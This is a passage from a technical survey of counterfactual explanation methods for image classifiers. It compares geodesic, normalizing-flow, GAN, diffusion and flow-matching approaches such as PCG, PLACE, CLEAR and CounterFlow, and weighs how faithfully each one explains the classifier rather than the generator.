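and the metric on codes is $J^\top G\,J$. A geodesic is a shortest path under such a metric.

Based on its formula, this metric should assign small distances to adversarial changes, although Zaher and colleagues say it assigns large ones. It measures a step by how much the step changes the robust features, and robust training makes those features respond weakly to adversarial changes. The large distances go to visible changes, such as a new pose or background. The metric can therefore discourage visible changes that the search doesn't need, but something else may have to keep the search away from adversarial examples.

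### How PCG searches

PCG optimises a whole path of codes, $z_0, \dots, z_T$. The first is the input's code and the last starts as the code of a real image that the classifier assigns to the target class. The search minimises the path's energy,

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k \frac{1}{N_k}\left\|h_k(D(z_{i+1})) - h_k(D(z_i))\right\|_2^2$$

Because the changes are squared, even steps give a lower energy than uneven ones. If the features must change by 1 in total over ten steps, ten changes of 0.1 give an energy of 0.5, while a single jump of 1 gives 5. An evenly spaced path of length $S$ has energy $S^2/2$, so the energy also acts as a squared similarity penalty once the endpoint is free to move.

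```
z_0 ← E(x)
z_T ← E(real image of the target class)
place z_1 ... z_{T-1} on the straight line between them
repeat 200 times:                        phase 1
    gradient step on energy; z_0 and z_T stay fixed
w ← 0.0001
repeat 300 times:                        phase 2
    gradient step on energy + w · ℓ(f(D(z_T)), t); only z_0 stays fixed
    every 50 steps:
        z_T ← valid code on the path closest to the input
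        add codes between the rest until the path has T + 1 again
        w ← 5 · w
return D(z_T)
```

Phase 1 smooths the path between the two real images. Phase 2 lets the endpoint move towards the input while the classification loss keeps it in the target class. The weight $w$ on the classification loss rises from 0.0001 to about 0.31, so the penalty weight used here, $\lambda = 1/w$, falls from 10,000 to 3.2.

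Every 50 steps, re-anchoring cuts off the part of the path beyond the closest valid code. The search has a fixed budget of 500 steps and no confidence threshold, so the final image may have a target probability only just high enough to change the label.

Zaher and colleagues tested PCG on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals (AFHQ), human faces (FFHQ), and healthy and diseased leaves (PlantVillage). They used StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 as generators instead of VAEs, and compared PCG with REVISE, plain gradient descent on the classification loss, and the two Riemannian searches by Pegios and colleagues. StyleGAN has no decoder variance, so the Riemannian searches ran without their uncertainty term, and the comparison doesn't test them as Pegios and colleagues designed them.

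The table shows results for the animal photographs with StyleGAN2. LPIPS measures the distance between two images using a pretrained network's features, and the robust versions of LPIPS and FID use features from a robust network.

| Method | FID | Robust FID | Robust LPIPS from input | Semantic margin | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.67 | −0.48 | 98% |
| Plain gradient | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.79 | −0.14 | 92% |
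| Riemannian | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 96% |
| Riemannian, classifier features | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 94% |
| PCG | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 95% |

PCG is well ahead on every measure except validity and L2 pixel distance. REVISE made smaller edits by L2 distance on all three datasets (0.73 against 1.14 on animals), as expected, since it penalises pixel distance. Zaher and colleagues measured the semantic margin with a different robust network from the one that guides the search. This is a sensible precaution, but the two networks may make the same mistakes. They report no test in which people labelled the edited images. In a separate experiment on feature layers, PCG's default settings gave a margin of 0.42 instead of 0.74, though both are far above the baselines.

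The 5% failure rate is surprising because every search starts from an image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. Unless encoding and decoding that image changed its class, the search began at a valid result and then moved away from it. Saving the closest valid image found during the search would recover most of these cases.

### Is it the metric or the starting point?

Every baseline starts from the input's code, whereas PCG also starts with a real image of the target class. Zaher and colleagues call this starting point "critical", but they don't test a baseline with the same advantage.

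Re-anchoring can work well without a special metric. On the parabola, the boundary is at 1, so the closest valid code among 11 evenly spaced from 0 to 3 is 1.2. Spacing 11 codes evenly from 0 to 1.2 and choosing again gives 1.08, whose image is 1.59 from the input. The boundary point is 1.41 from the input, so two rounds come close to it without computing a gradient.

Earlier methods work similarly. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) draws a straight line in latent space from the input to a real example with a different outcome, takes the first point that meets its criterion, and then adjusts it slightly to reduce an anomaly score. *Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Space Projection and Interpolation* (2021) introduced SharpShooter, a related method for binary classifiers. Neither would be hard to run with StyleGAN on the same photographs.

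PCG's experiments with a constant weight on the classification loss also suggest that the starting point matters, because the results looked most like real target images when the search moved them least from the real target image it began with. With a weight of 4, the edits were large (LPIPS 0.51) and had an FID of 7.4. With a weight of 0.0001, the edits were much smaller (LPIPS 0.05) but had an FID of 11.8, and only 37% of all endpoints stayed in the target class.

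However, the choice of starting dog photograph made little difference to the final image. Zaher and colleagues ran the search from 15 dog photographs for each cat, and the resulting images differed from one another only 21% as much as random dog photographs do, measured by LPIPS. Every search began with a dog, so this doesn't show what would happen without one.

Robust features also appear to help by themselves. In one test, Zaher and colleagues ran the plain search from the input's code, with no special metric, on a robust classifier. The robust FID was 16.6, compared with 39.7 for an ordinary classifier and 9.4 for PCG, so robustness alone closed about three quarters of the gap between the ordinary classifier and PCG. But this method, like Clarity, replaces the classifier that the edit should explain.

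The metric has a clearer effect on the intermediate images. With both endpoints fixed, straight paths and paths based on pixel distances or ordinary features passed through blends and distorted textures, while the robust metric gave smoother transitions. The average LPIPS change between neighbouring images was 0.07 for PCG and 0.51 for a straight line. The 0.51 figure is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which the input and the final edit are only 0.24 apart.

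Separating the effect of the starting point from that of the metric would take four searches, pairing each of the two starting points with an ordinary metric and a robust one. Until someone runs them, it is reasonable to credit PCG's improvement to the combination.

### Penalising improbable codes

A search can also estimate how probable a code is and penalise low values. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, do this with a method called PLACE. They train a plain autoencoder, then fit a normalizing flow to its codes. A normalizing flow is an invertible network $F$ that maps a complicated distribution to a simple one, $p_0$, usually a Gaussian. Because it is invertible, it gives an exact density for each code under its learned distribution:

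$$\log p_F(z|t) = \log p_0(F(z)|t) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\right|$$

Where the codes lie close together, the flow spreads them out to fit the simple distribution, which makes the determinant and therefore the density large. Because the density is conditioned on the target class $t$, a code typical of a frowning face can have a low density when the target is a smile.

PLACE minimises

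$$\lambda_1 \max(0.5 + \varepsilon - f_t(D(z)),\, 0) + \lambda_2\|z - z_0\|_2 - \lambda_3 \log p_F(z|t) + \lambda_4\,\text{LPIPS}(x, D(z))$$

The classification term falls to zero once the target probability reaches $0.5 + \varepsilon$ (0.55 on faces), so it doesn't push the edit any further into the target class. Dividing all the weights by $\lambda_1$ gives code distance a weight of 0.001 for faces and 0.1 for MNIST, and the density term a weight of 0.002 for faces and 1 for MNIST.

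The density term has no such cut-off, so it continues to reward a code for becoming more probable than the codes of real images. As with the VAE's prior, the most probable code in a latent space with many dimensions may not be typical. Lenkiewicz and colleagues could stop rewarding density once it reaches the level of held-out images from the target class.

They compared PLACE with REVISE and Clarity on a smile classifier for CelebA faces. All three methods had a validity of 100%.

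| Method | LPIPS from input | FID | L2 distance | Log density | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.244 | 105.0 | 79.0 | −2,210 | 10,424 |
| REVISE | 0.952 | 442.7 | 265.4 | −1,909 | 4,269 |
| PLACE | 0.210 | 124.3 | 92.7 | −1,951 | 7,526 |

Log density ranks the methods in the opposite order to FID. REVISE has the highest density but by far the least realistic images by FID, while Clarity has the lowest density and the best FID. PLACE's images are closest to the originals by LPIPS, but its objective includes LPIPS. On this evidence, a high density under the flow doesn't make an image realistic. The flow gives a density only for the code, and the decoder may still turn a probable code into a poor image.

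On MNIST, where the tasks included turning a 0 into an 8 and a 1 into a 5, PLACE raised the log density to −120.7, compared with −134.1 for Clarity and −135.7 for REVISE. Its edits were about 15% larger. Lenkiewicz and colleagues report no FID or human judgement for the digits, so the main evidence that PLACE's images are more plausible is their log density, which PLACE directly maximises.

### What the methods cost

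On one H100 graphics processor, the plain search took 1.6 minutes per animal photograph, PCG 3.4 and the Riemannian search 5.7. The Riemannian search is slowest because at each step it has to solve a system of equations, $M r = \nabla_z \ell$, by an iterative approximation that passes through the generator many times. The system is trivial to solve for a five-number code. PCG uses only ordinary gradients and processes all the images on its path together. Doubling the path from 10 steps to 20 raised PCG's time to 7.2 minutes and made the path little smoother.

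The table compares how much time each approach takes and what it needs besides an encoder, a decoder and the classifier. The first two time ratios are relative to the plain search, and the last is relative to REVISE.

| Approach | What else it needs | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Riemannian search | Network for the decoder's uncertainty | 3.6 (without that network) |
| PCG | Robust network, real target image | 2.1 |
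| PLACE | Normalizing flow, network for LPIPS | 1.8 on faces, 25 on MNIST |

Each additional model can fail in a different way. If the uncertainty network gives a low $\sigma$ where there are no data, the Riemannian search will not avoid that region. A flow can give a high density to a code that decodes to a poor image, as the REVISE result suggests.

PCG's robust network resists only small changes to images like those in its training set. Zaher and colleagues warn that the metric becomes less meaningful when the generator's images differ greatly from that set. This is a particular concern for medical scans, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. A hospital might have to train a robust network on its own scans, which Zaher and colleagues acknowledge may be impractical when data or computing power is scarce.

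## Do stronger generative models solve the problem?

Replacing the VAE with a stronger generative model makes the edited images much sharper. It also changes how a program finds the starting code, how much of the original image the encoding preserves and, with diffusion models, what ends the search.

### Finding a starting code for a GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. Blur would give a generated image away, so the generator learns to produce sharp detail. But a basic GAN has no encoder. The program must first find a code whose image matches the input, which is called inversion. One way is to run a separate gradient search:

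$$z_0 = \arg\min_z\; d(x, G(z))$$

where $G$ is the generator. The counterfactual search then starts from $z_0$.

Inversion has its own reconstruction error. Suppose a generator produces only points on the parabola, and the input is $(1, 0.5)$, slightly off the curve. The closest image it can produce is $(0.79, 0.63)$, at distance 0.24, so the target probability falls from 0.38 to 0.31 before the counterfactual search begins. A VAE's error usually shows up as blur, whereas a GAN is more likely to return a sharp image with a few details replaced, which is harder to notice.

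Goldwasser and Hooker call their method Counterfactual Attacks because it runs an adversarial attack on the latent code instead of the pixels. It works with any generator that has a short latent code and a way to encode images into it. For CelebA faces, which they inverted into StyleGAN3's latent space, the search stopped when the classifier's score reached 0.75 if it had to rise, or 0.25 if it had to fall. The search has no similarity penalty, so it does not correct a bad inversion, and some of the faces inverted poorly.

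*Explaining in Style* (2021) includes the classifier in StyleGAN's training, then searches the latent code for a few attributes that affect the classifier's output. This makes the latent code reflect the classifier's decisions, but each new classifier requires training a new GAN.

### Flows reconstruct the input exactly

A normalizing flow has no reconstruction error, because running it backwards gives the input's exact code. *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?* (2022) mentions a method that uses gradient ascent on a flow's code to raise the classifier's probability for the target class, then maps the result back to an image. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) describes a similar approach by Dombrowski and colleagues, called diffeomorphic counterfactuals (a diffeomorphism is a smooth map with a smooth inverse).

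A flow, as Kostrzewa and colleagues define it, is an invertible map from $d$ numbers to $d$ numbers, so the code for an MNIST digit has 784 numbers, as many as the image has pixels. Every image has a code, including the noisy 4, so the flow doesn't rule out any image, but it does make unrealistic ones hard to reach.

The parabola shows how. Suppose real images lie within about 0.01 of the curve, and a flow maps a two-number Gaussian code to

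$$(z_1,\; z_1^2 + 0.01\,z_2)$$

The pixel search returns $(1.2, 0.6)$, whose code is $(1.2, -84)$. The flow can reproduce this image exactly, but the second code number is 84 standard deviations from the mean. At the input $(0, 0)$, the pixel gradient of the score is $(2, 1)$. Multiplying it by the Jacobian's transpose gives a code gradient of $(2, 0.01)$, and a small step along that gradient moves the image in the direction $(2, 0.0001)$. The latent search therefore stays very close to the curve, although the flow can also produce images off it.

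Invertible models reconstruct images exactly, but Zeid and Bender say that they are limited in what they can express and scale poorly to high resolutions. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would need a code of more than three million numbers.

### Guidance during denoising

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, turn noise into an autoencoder's code in the same way, and the decoder then turns the code into an image. The code is much longer than in the earlier examples. The autoencoder used in *CLEAR* turns a 256-by-256 colour image into 4,096 numbers, so its decoder alone probably rules out far fewer unrealistic images than one with a ten-number code, and the denoising model rules out most of them.

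The search adds some noise to the input's code and then removes it, using the classifier to steer each step. The version below uses flow matching, in which a network predicts a velocity $v$ that points from the clean code towards the noise.

```
s0 ← starting noise level;  s ← s0
z  ← (1 − s) · E(x) + s · noise
repeat N times:
    v  ← predicted velocity at z
    x' ← D(z − s · v)                      estimate the finished image
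    g  ← gradient of ℓ(f_t(x')) with respect to z
    z  ← z − (s0 / N) · (v + w · g)        remove noise and steer
    s  ← s − s0 / N
return D(z)
```

Ordinary classifiers are not trained on noisy images, so the method gives the classifier an estimate of the finished image. If $v$ is exactly the noise minus the clean code, then $z - sv$ is the clean code. Some versions also add a similarity penalty to the classification loss.

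The loop ends when the noise is gone, without checking the label, so the starting noise, the number of steps $N$ and the guidance scale $w$ determine how far the edit goes. *CLEAR* reports how these settings affect edits that add or remove a smile on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA. In *CLEAR*, the guidance scale is an upper limit on the classifier's influence.

| Starting noise | Steps | Guidance scale | FID | Attributes changed per edit | Valid |
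|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 2.18 | 1.30 | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 8 | 3.40 | 1.42 | 86.4% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 8 | 5.42 | 3.27 | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 8 | 2.98 | 1.35 | 90.1% |
| 0.4 | 40 | 8 | 3.66 | 1.51 | 99.5% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 4 | 2.21 | 1.30 | 93.5% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 12 | 5.82 | 3.40 | 99.7% |

Raising the noise from 0.4 to 0.6 hardly affects validity but more than doubles the number of attributes that change, much as setting the confidence threshold too high makes an edit larger than necessary. At 0.2, about one search in seven fails. Every image gets the same schedule, however close it is to the decision boundary. A program can still check the finished images and rerun the failures with more noise, but this applies the stopping rule after each full run rather than during it.

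### The consensus filter

Steering a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier doesn't reliably produce good images. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* reports that the basic version of its method (LDCE) gave blurry and unrealistic results, so it adds a filter that compares the classifier's gradient with one computed from the diffusion model.

The filter compares the classifier's gradient with a second estimate, which comes from running the generative model twice, once with the target class $t$ as a prompt and once without. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two predictions estimates the gradient of $\log p(t|x)$, which the classifier's gradient also estimates. At each position in the latent code, the filter measures the angle between the two gradients and sets the classifier's gradient there to zero if the angle exceeds a threshold, usually 45° or 50°.

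The 45° threshold is strict, because Stable Diffusion's latent code has four numbers at each position, and two random directions in four dimensions are within 45° of each other only 9% of the time. For faces, LDCE uses a 90° threshold, which half of all random directions would pass.

The table shows the filter's effect on 10,000 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-50 as the classifier. One version of LDCE uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet classes, and the other uses Stable Diffusion with a text prompt.

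| Version | FID without filter | FID with filter | Valid without filter | Valid with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 21.7 | 14.0 | 98.4% | 83.1% |
| Text prompt | 38.0 | 21.0 | 98.5% | 84.4% |

The images become more realistic, but about one search in six now fails. Some of the improvement in FID may come from these failures, since an image that stays in its original class can still look like an ordinary photograph.

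The filter also removes parts of the gradient that the diffusion model doesn't associate with the target class. Those parts could show that the classifier relies on something unusual, which may be exactly what a developer wants to see. "Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations" (LDCE) acknowledges that the filter can suppress the classifier's signal, and recommends running the search several times with different noise.

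LDCE also sometimes distorted people's faces and bodies, and it struggled when the target was very different from the original, such as when turning a birdhouse into an umbrella.

### Smoothed gradients

SCE-LITE-HQ, the method by Zeid and Bender, deals with noisy gradients by replacing the classifier during the search with a copy trained to imitate its outputs. The copy has smoother activation functions, and they train it with softened labels and adversarial examples. They also train it on blends of two images, labelled with the same blend of their classes. This gives the copy examples from the gap between classes, where Theobald and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier's confidence jumps.

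The search runs for a fixed number of steps in the latent space of Stable Diffusion 3, or of a similar model for microscope images of tissue. At each step, the program restores the original latent code in regions that have barely changed, which keeps the edit local. Neither generator needs further training, and the method works on images of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

Zeid and Bender tested what the smoothing contributes by changing hair colour on CelebA faces using different gradients. They call a label change non-adversarial if a smoothed classifier's label also changes.

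| Source of the gradient | Label changes that are non-adversarial | Edits that change the smoothed classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 44.4% | 28.0% |
| Original classifier, averaged over noisy copies (SmoothGrad) | 80.0% | 56.0% |
| Smoothed copy | 86.7% | 72.0% |

The method in the bottom row has an unfair advantage, because Zeid and Bender train the judging classifier in the same way as the one that guides the search. SmoothGrad is better evidence that smoothing helps, because it uses only the original classifier and its share of non-adversarial changes is still nearly twice that of the plain gradient.

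They don't report ordinary validity, but the table gives an upper limit on it. If both columns use the same images and the same smoothed classifier, at most 72.0/86.7, or 83%, of the edits in the bottom row changed the original classifier's label. A search guided by a smoothed copy can change the copy's label without changing the original's.

On an H100 graphics processor, SCE-LITE-HQ took 0.66 seconds per face, compared with 1.76 for FastDiME and about 25 to 32 for three other diffusion methods, all with the same dataset and type of classifier. The 40 images took only 26 seconds in total, so the timing probably excludes training the smoothed copy. Including that training would make the speed advantage much smaller for someone with only a few images to explain.

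### Cooperative and conflicting guidance

*CLEAR* keeps the original classifier and compares its gradient with the direction in which the flow model is already moving the code. Let $v$ now point from noise towards the clean image, and let $u$ be the classifier's push, the negative gradient of its loss. If the angle between them is 90° or less, the method uses all of $u$. If the angle is larger, it splits $u$ into a part along $v$, which opposes the flow, and a part at right angles to it, then reduces the opposing part by the fraction

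$$\beta = \min\left(\frac{-\cos(u, v)}{0.5},\; 1\right)$$

For example, let $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (-1, 10)$. The angle is 96°, its cosine is −0.10 and $\beta$ is 0.20, so the push becomes $(-0.8, 10)$. Because this push is longer than $v$, the method shrinks it to the length of $v$ and then adds it to $v$, which gives $(0.92, 1.00)$. The code still moves towards a clean image, and the classifier's push moves it almost entirely sideways.

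On average, *CLEAR* retained 83% to 89% of the opposing part. Although this is close to all of it, retaining all of it doubled the FID on the smile task from 2.18 to 4.47. Removing all of it raised the FID to 3.66 and cut validity from 99.6% to 95.6%. The benefit of partial removal probably comes from the minority of steps where the conflict is strong.

The method also limits where the edit can happen. It uses Grad-CAM, which scores image regions by their influence on a class, to select the most influential pixels for the target class. These pixels make up 5% of the image for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet. The method keeps the largest connected region, adds a small margin and updates the region at every step. At the end, it copies every pixel outside the region from the original image.

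### Comparing methods on the same classifier

Most published scores can't be compared, because FID and validity depend on the dataset and the classifier. For example, DiVE's FID for smiles was 29.4 in its own tests on CelebA but 107.0 on CelebA-HQ. A face-recognition network matched 97.3% of DiVE's edits to the original person in the first case and 35.7% in the second.

The smile task on CelebA-HQ allows a fairer comparison because several groups have used it with the same classifier, a DenseNet-121. DiME steers a diffusion model in pixel space, and MaskDiME adds a mask that confines the edit. ACE also works in pixel space and uses a diffusion model to turn an adversarial attack into a realistic change. The split FID (sFID) compares the edits of one half of the dataset with the originals of the other half, so a method can't lower it by copying most of each original.

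| Method | Where the generator works | FID | sFID | Attributes changed per edit | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | VAE code | 107.0 | – | 7.41 | – |
| DiME | Pixels | 18.1 | 27.7 | 2.63 | 97.0% |
| LDCE, text prompt | Latent diffusion | 13.3 | 25.5 | 2.57 | 93.0% |
| ACE (L1) | Pixels | 3.2 | 20.2 | 1.56 | 95.0% |
| MaskDiME | Pixels | 2.5 | 18.1 | 1.41 | 99.4% |
| *CLEAR* | Latent flow matching | 2.2 | 17.4 | 1.30 | 99.6% |

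All the newer methods perform far better than DiVE, but FID exaggerates the differences among them. *CLEAR* has about a sixth of LDCE's FID but two thirds of its sFID, as one would expect when most of the pixels are copied from the original images.

On the same graphics processor, *CLEAR* processed 1,000 of these images 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME. Nobody has timed *CLEAR* and SCE-LITE-HQ on the same hardware, so it is unclear which is faster.

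The methods rank differently on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 and three pairs of classes, a pixel method called RCSB had a lower FID than *CLEAR* on every pair. For zebras and sorrel horses, the FID was 8.0 against 24.3, although *CLEAR* changed the label slightly more often. DiME changed the label for 97% of the faces in the smile task but for none of the ImageNet photographs, so success on faces is weak evidence that a method can handle harder edits.

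### Is a latent space still needed?

In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) train a flow that turns an image of one class into an image of another by changing its pixels directly, without a latent code or a search.

For training, each image is paired with a similar one from the target class, such as a slanted 4 with a slanted 9. Given a point on the straight line between the two images, the network learns to predict the direction from the first to the second. A classification loss, with a weight of 0.1, also rewards steps that the classifier assigns to the target class. To edit a new image, the program starts from the original pixels and follows the predicted direction for 40 steps. It uses the classifier only to find the original class and computes no gradients.

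All the methods were tested on the same classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of object. CounterFlow reached the target class every time. C3LT, which learns a separate transformation of a GAN's code for each pair of classes, reached it 99% of the time, but its FID against real images of the target class was worse, at 115.0 compared with 62.5 for CounterFlow. C3LT also used more than twice as many arithmetic operations per image as CounterFlow. FastDiME used about 900 times as many as CounterFlow and succeeded 16% of the time.

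On MNIST, the comparison included LeapFactual, which uses a flow to move a VAE code back towards noise under the original class, then forward again under the target class. LeapFactual's results stayed closer to the original digits, while CounterFlow's looked more like real digits of the target class.

A VAE still helps to train CounterFlow, because Sevellec and colleagues measure the similarity of two images by the distance between their VAE codes. When images were paired at random instead, validity on CIFAR-10 barely changed (99.9%), but the FID against the original class rose from 117 to 125. The classification loss matters more, since only 68.9% of the edits changed the label without it.

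These results show that a good edit of a small image doesn't require a latent code at inference time. They are weaker evidence that each edit stays close to its original, because FID compares whole sets of images. The published examples keep colours and backgrounds, but Sevellec and colleagues don't report the distance between each original and its edit.

For larger images, MaskDiME does nearly as well as *CLEAR* without using a latent space, so the latent space's main advantage there seems to be speed. CounterFlow hasn't been tested at that size. ImageNet has 999,000 ordered pairs of classes, compared with 90 for CIFAR-10, and training the flow from scratch was beyond the researchers' budget. CounterFlow also trains with the classifier it will explain, whereas *CLEAR* uses existing models without training anything.

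### The autoencoder still changes the background

Latent diffusion still uses an encoder and a decoder, so it still has their reconstruction error. Without its final pixel-copying step, *CLEAR* produced an average squared change of 0.011 outside the edited region. This is a root-mean-square change of about 0.1 per pixel, which is a tenth of the range from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or a twentieth if they run from −1 to 1.

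In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), Luu, Le and colleagues tried to remove the error by tuning the decoder and the background's code for each image over 500 steps. The squared error in the background was still 0.005 after tuning and 0.008 in the finished edit, and each image took about 150 seconds. Copying the original background pixels is simpler and reproduces the background exactly, but it doesn't ensure that the program chose the right region, and it can leave a visible seam at the edge.

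### Sharper images make failures harder to see

When a VAE search fails, it often produces a smudge or an arbitrary symbol, so the viewer can see that something went wrong. A stronger generator can fail by producing a clean photograph that the classifier assigns to the target class but a person would not. The ablation by Zeid and Bender suggests that this is common. When they searched through Stable Diffusion 3 using the original classifier's gradient, more than half of the edits that changed that classifier's label did not change the smoothed classifier's label.

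In the CounterFlow experiments, some label changes also probably depended on weaknesses in the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. When Sevellec and colleagues replaced it with one trained to resist adversarial examples, validity fell from 100% to 83.5%, but the FID against the target class improved from 62.5 to 55.7. Because the new classifier had fewer weaknesses to exploit, an edited image had to look more like the target class before the label changed.

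A general-purpose generator adds another complication because it can produce realistic images of a kind that the classifier never receives. A VAE trained on one hospital's scans can draw only on those scans, but Stable Diffusion has learned from a vast range of pictures. Its edit of a scan might therefore convince a layperson and still contain something that no scanner would record. "Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations" (LDCE) warns that such models may perform poorly on biomedical images.

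Blind labelling by people, as described earlier, would measure how often these failures occur. The evaluations of *CLEAR*, SCE-LITE-HQ and CounterFlow rely on automatic measures instead, most of which use the features or labels of other neural networks.

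## Does the edit explain the classifier or the generative model?

The edit is meant to explain the classifier, but it also depends on the generative model. The classifier supplies the gradient and the label, while the decoder determines which images the search can reach. If the classifier relies on a feature that the decoder can't produce, the search has to change the label in some other way, and the result may still look convincing. The edit can therefore reflect what the VAE learned about the data without showing what the classifier uses.

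### A texture that the decoder can't draw

Suppose one specialist hospital contributes nearly all the tumour scans in a training set, and its scanner leaves a faint grain on every image. A classifier can then detect tumours mainly from the grain. Let $a$ measure how tumour-like the shapes in a scan are and $b$ how strong the grain is, with both at 0 in a typical healthy scan and 1 in a typical tumour scan. The classifier computes $a + 6b - 3$ and outputs "tumour" when the result is above 0. A VAE loses fine detail first, so suppose its decoder always produces images with $b = 0$.

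| Image | Shape | Grain | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy scan | 0 | 0 | −3 | Healthy |
| Tumour scan | 1 | 1 | 4 | Tumour |
| Healthy scan with grain added | 0 | 1 | 3 | Tumour |
| Healthy scan with tumour shape added | 1 | 0 | −2 | Healthy |
| Edit of the healthy scan found by latent search | 3.1 | 0 | 0.1 | Tumour |
| VAE's reconstruction of the tumour scan | 1 | 0 | −2 | Healthy |

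Adding grain changes the label of the healthy scan, and adding an ordinary tumour does not. But no number in the latent code affects the grain, so the decoder's Jacobian removes it from the gradient. The search can only exaggerate the tumour's shape, which ends up about three times as pronounced as in a real tumour. A doctor who saw this edit would conclude that the classifier judges scans by shape, and would have no reason to suspect the scanner.

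Reconstructing the tumour scan reveals the problem because the label changes before any search begins. The healthy scan has no grain to lose, so reconstructing it doesn't reveal the problem. The reconstruction check therefore has to include images from both classes.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful counterfactual. The image must be realistic, the classifier must also assign the target class to realistic images very close to it, and the edit must run along the normal of the decision boundary, the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest. In the scan example, the normal is $(1, 6)$ and the edit runs along $(1, 0)$. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.16, so the edit clearly fails the third condition.

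For images, however, the last condition can conflict with the first. On the parabola, the pixel search moves exactly along the normal and returns an unrealistic image, while the realistic boundary point $(1, 1)$ has a cosine of 0.95. The normal of a real image classifier often looks like noise, so many good edits would have a much lower cosine. The 2026 paper doesn't test its conditions directly, because nobody has a formula for the set of realistic images. It uses indirect tests instead, such as checking whether the edit also changes a second model's label.

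### Plausible edits and faithful edits

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) made the objection measurable in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They call an edit plausible if it could have come from $p(x|t)$, the real distribution of target-class inputs, and faithful if it could have come from $p_f(x|t)$, the classifier's learned distribution of target-class inputs.

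An edit can be valid without being faithful. In one example, three methods each edited the same handwritten 9 so that the classifier gave it a very high probability of being a 7. The 2017 pixel search returned an image almost identical to the original 9, another pixel method returned something that looked like an adversarial example, and REVISE returned a much more plausible 7. These images suggest very different things about how the classifier recognises a 7.

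A classifier doesn't normally come with a distribution over inputs, so Altmeyer and colleagues build one from its scores. Let $s_t(x)$ be the score for the target class before the classifier converts its scores to probabilities. They define the energy as $E_t(x) = -s_t(x)$ and give low-energy inputs a high density:

$$p_f(x|t) \propto e^{-E_t(x)}$$

To draw samples, they start from a random input and repeat the step

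$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla_x E_t(x) + \epsilon r$$

where $r$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient pulls the input towards a high target score, and the noise keeps the samples from all ending in the same place. The unfaithfulness of an edit is its average distance from these samples. Its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the target class.

They also designed a search, ECCCo, that adds the energy of the edited input and a penalty on uncertain predictions to the usual loss and similarity penalty. By default, ECCCo changes the inputs directly, without a generative model. The table, in which lower values are better, compares it with REVISE and the 2017 search on California Housing, a tabular dataset. One classifier is an ensemble of ordinary networks, and the other is an ensemble of joint energy models, which are also trained to generate realistic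 inputs.

| Method | Unfaithfulness, ordinary networks | Implausibility, ordinary networks | Unfaithfulness, energy models | Implausibility, energy models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

REVISE's edits are equally plausible for both kinds of classifier, so someone who saw only those edits couldn't tell which kind had learned more about realistic records. ECCCo's edits are implausible for the ordinary networks and much more plausible for the energy models. This contrast is the paper's best evidence for the objection. But for the energy models, REVISE scores as well as ECCCo on faithfulness, even though ECCCo minimises the same energy that generates the reference samples.

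The evidence from images is much weaker. On MNIST, Altmeyer and colleagues measured distance by structural dissimilarity, which compares local patterns of brightness. For a simple network, unfaithfulness was 0.248 for REVISE, 0.247 for the 2017 search and 0.243 for ECCCo. For a convolutional network, REVISE and ECCCo tied at 0.248. Restricting ECCCo to the main directions of variation in the digits raised its unfaithfulness on the simple network from 0.243 to 0.246. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that this network responds to variation the restriction removes, as in the scan example, but the difference is tiny.

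There is also a problem with the measure itself. A classifier with several classes computes its probabilities as

$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{s_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x)}}$$

Adding the same function $c(x)$ to every class score multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by $e^{c(x)}$, so the probabilities don't change. But it also reweights $p_f(x|t)$ by $e^{c(x)}$. If $c$ is larger for brighter images, the "faithful" edits become brighter, even though the classifier treats every image as before. Energy-model training determines $c$, unlike ordinary training, so unfaithfulness means more for a classifier trained as an energy model.

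### Changing the classifier instead

*Counterfactual Training*, from January 2026, starts from the view that the classifier is responsible for implausible explanations. During training, the program regularly searches for edits of the training data and adds this term to the loss:

$$E_t(x^+) - E_t(x')$$

where $x^+$ is a real example of the target class and $x'$ is a finished edit. Lowering the term raises the classifier's score for the real example and reduces its score for the edit, so implausible edits gradually stop working. Unfinished edits that have changed each input only slightly serve as adversarial examples, which the classifier must keep assigning to the original class.

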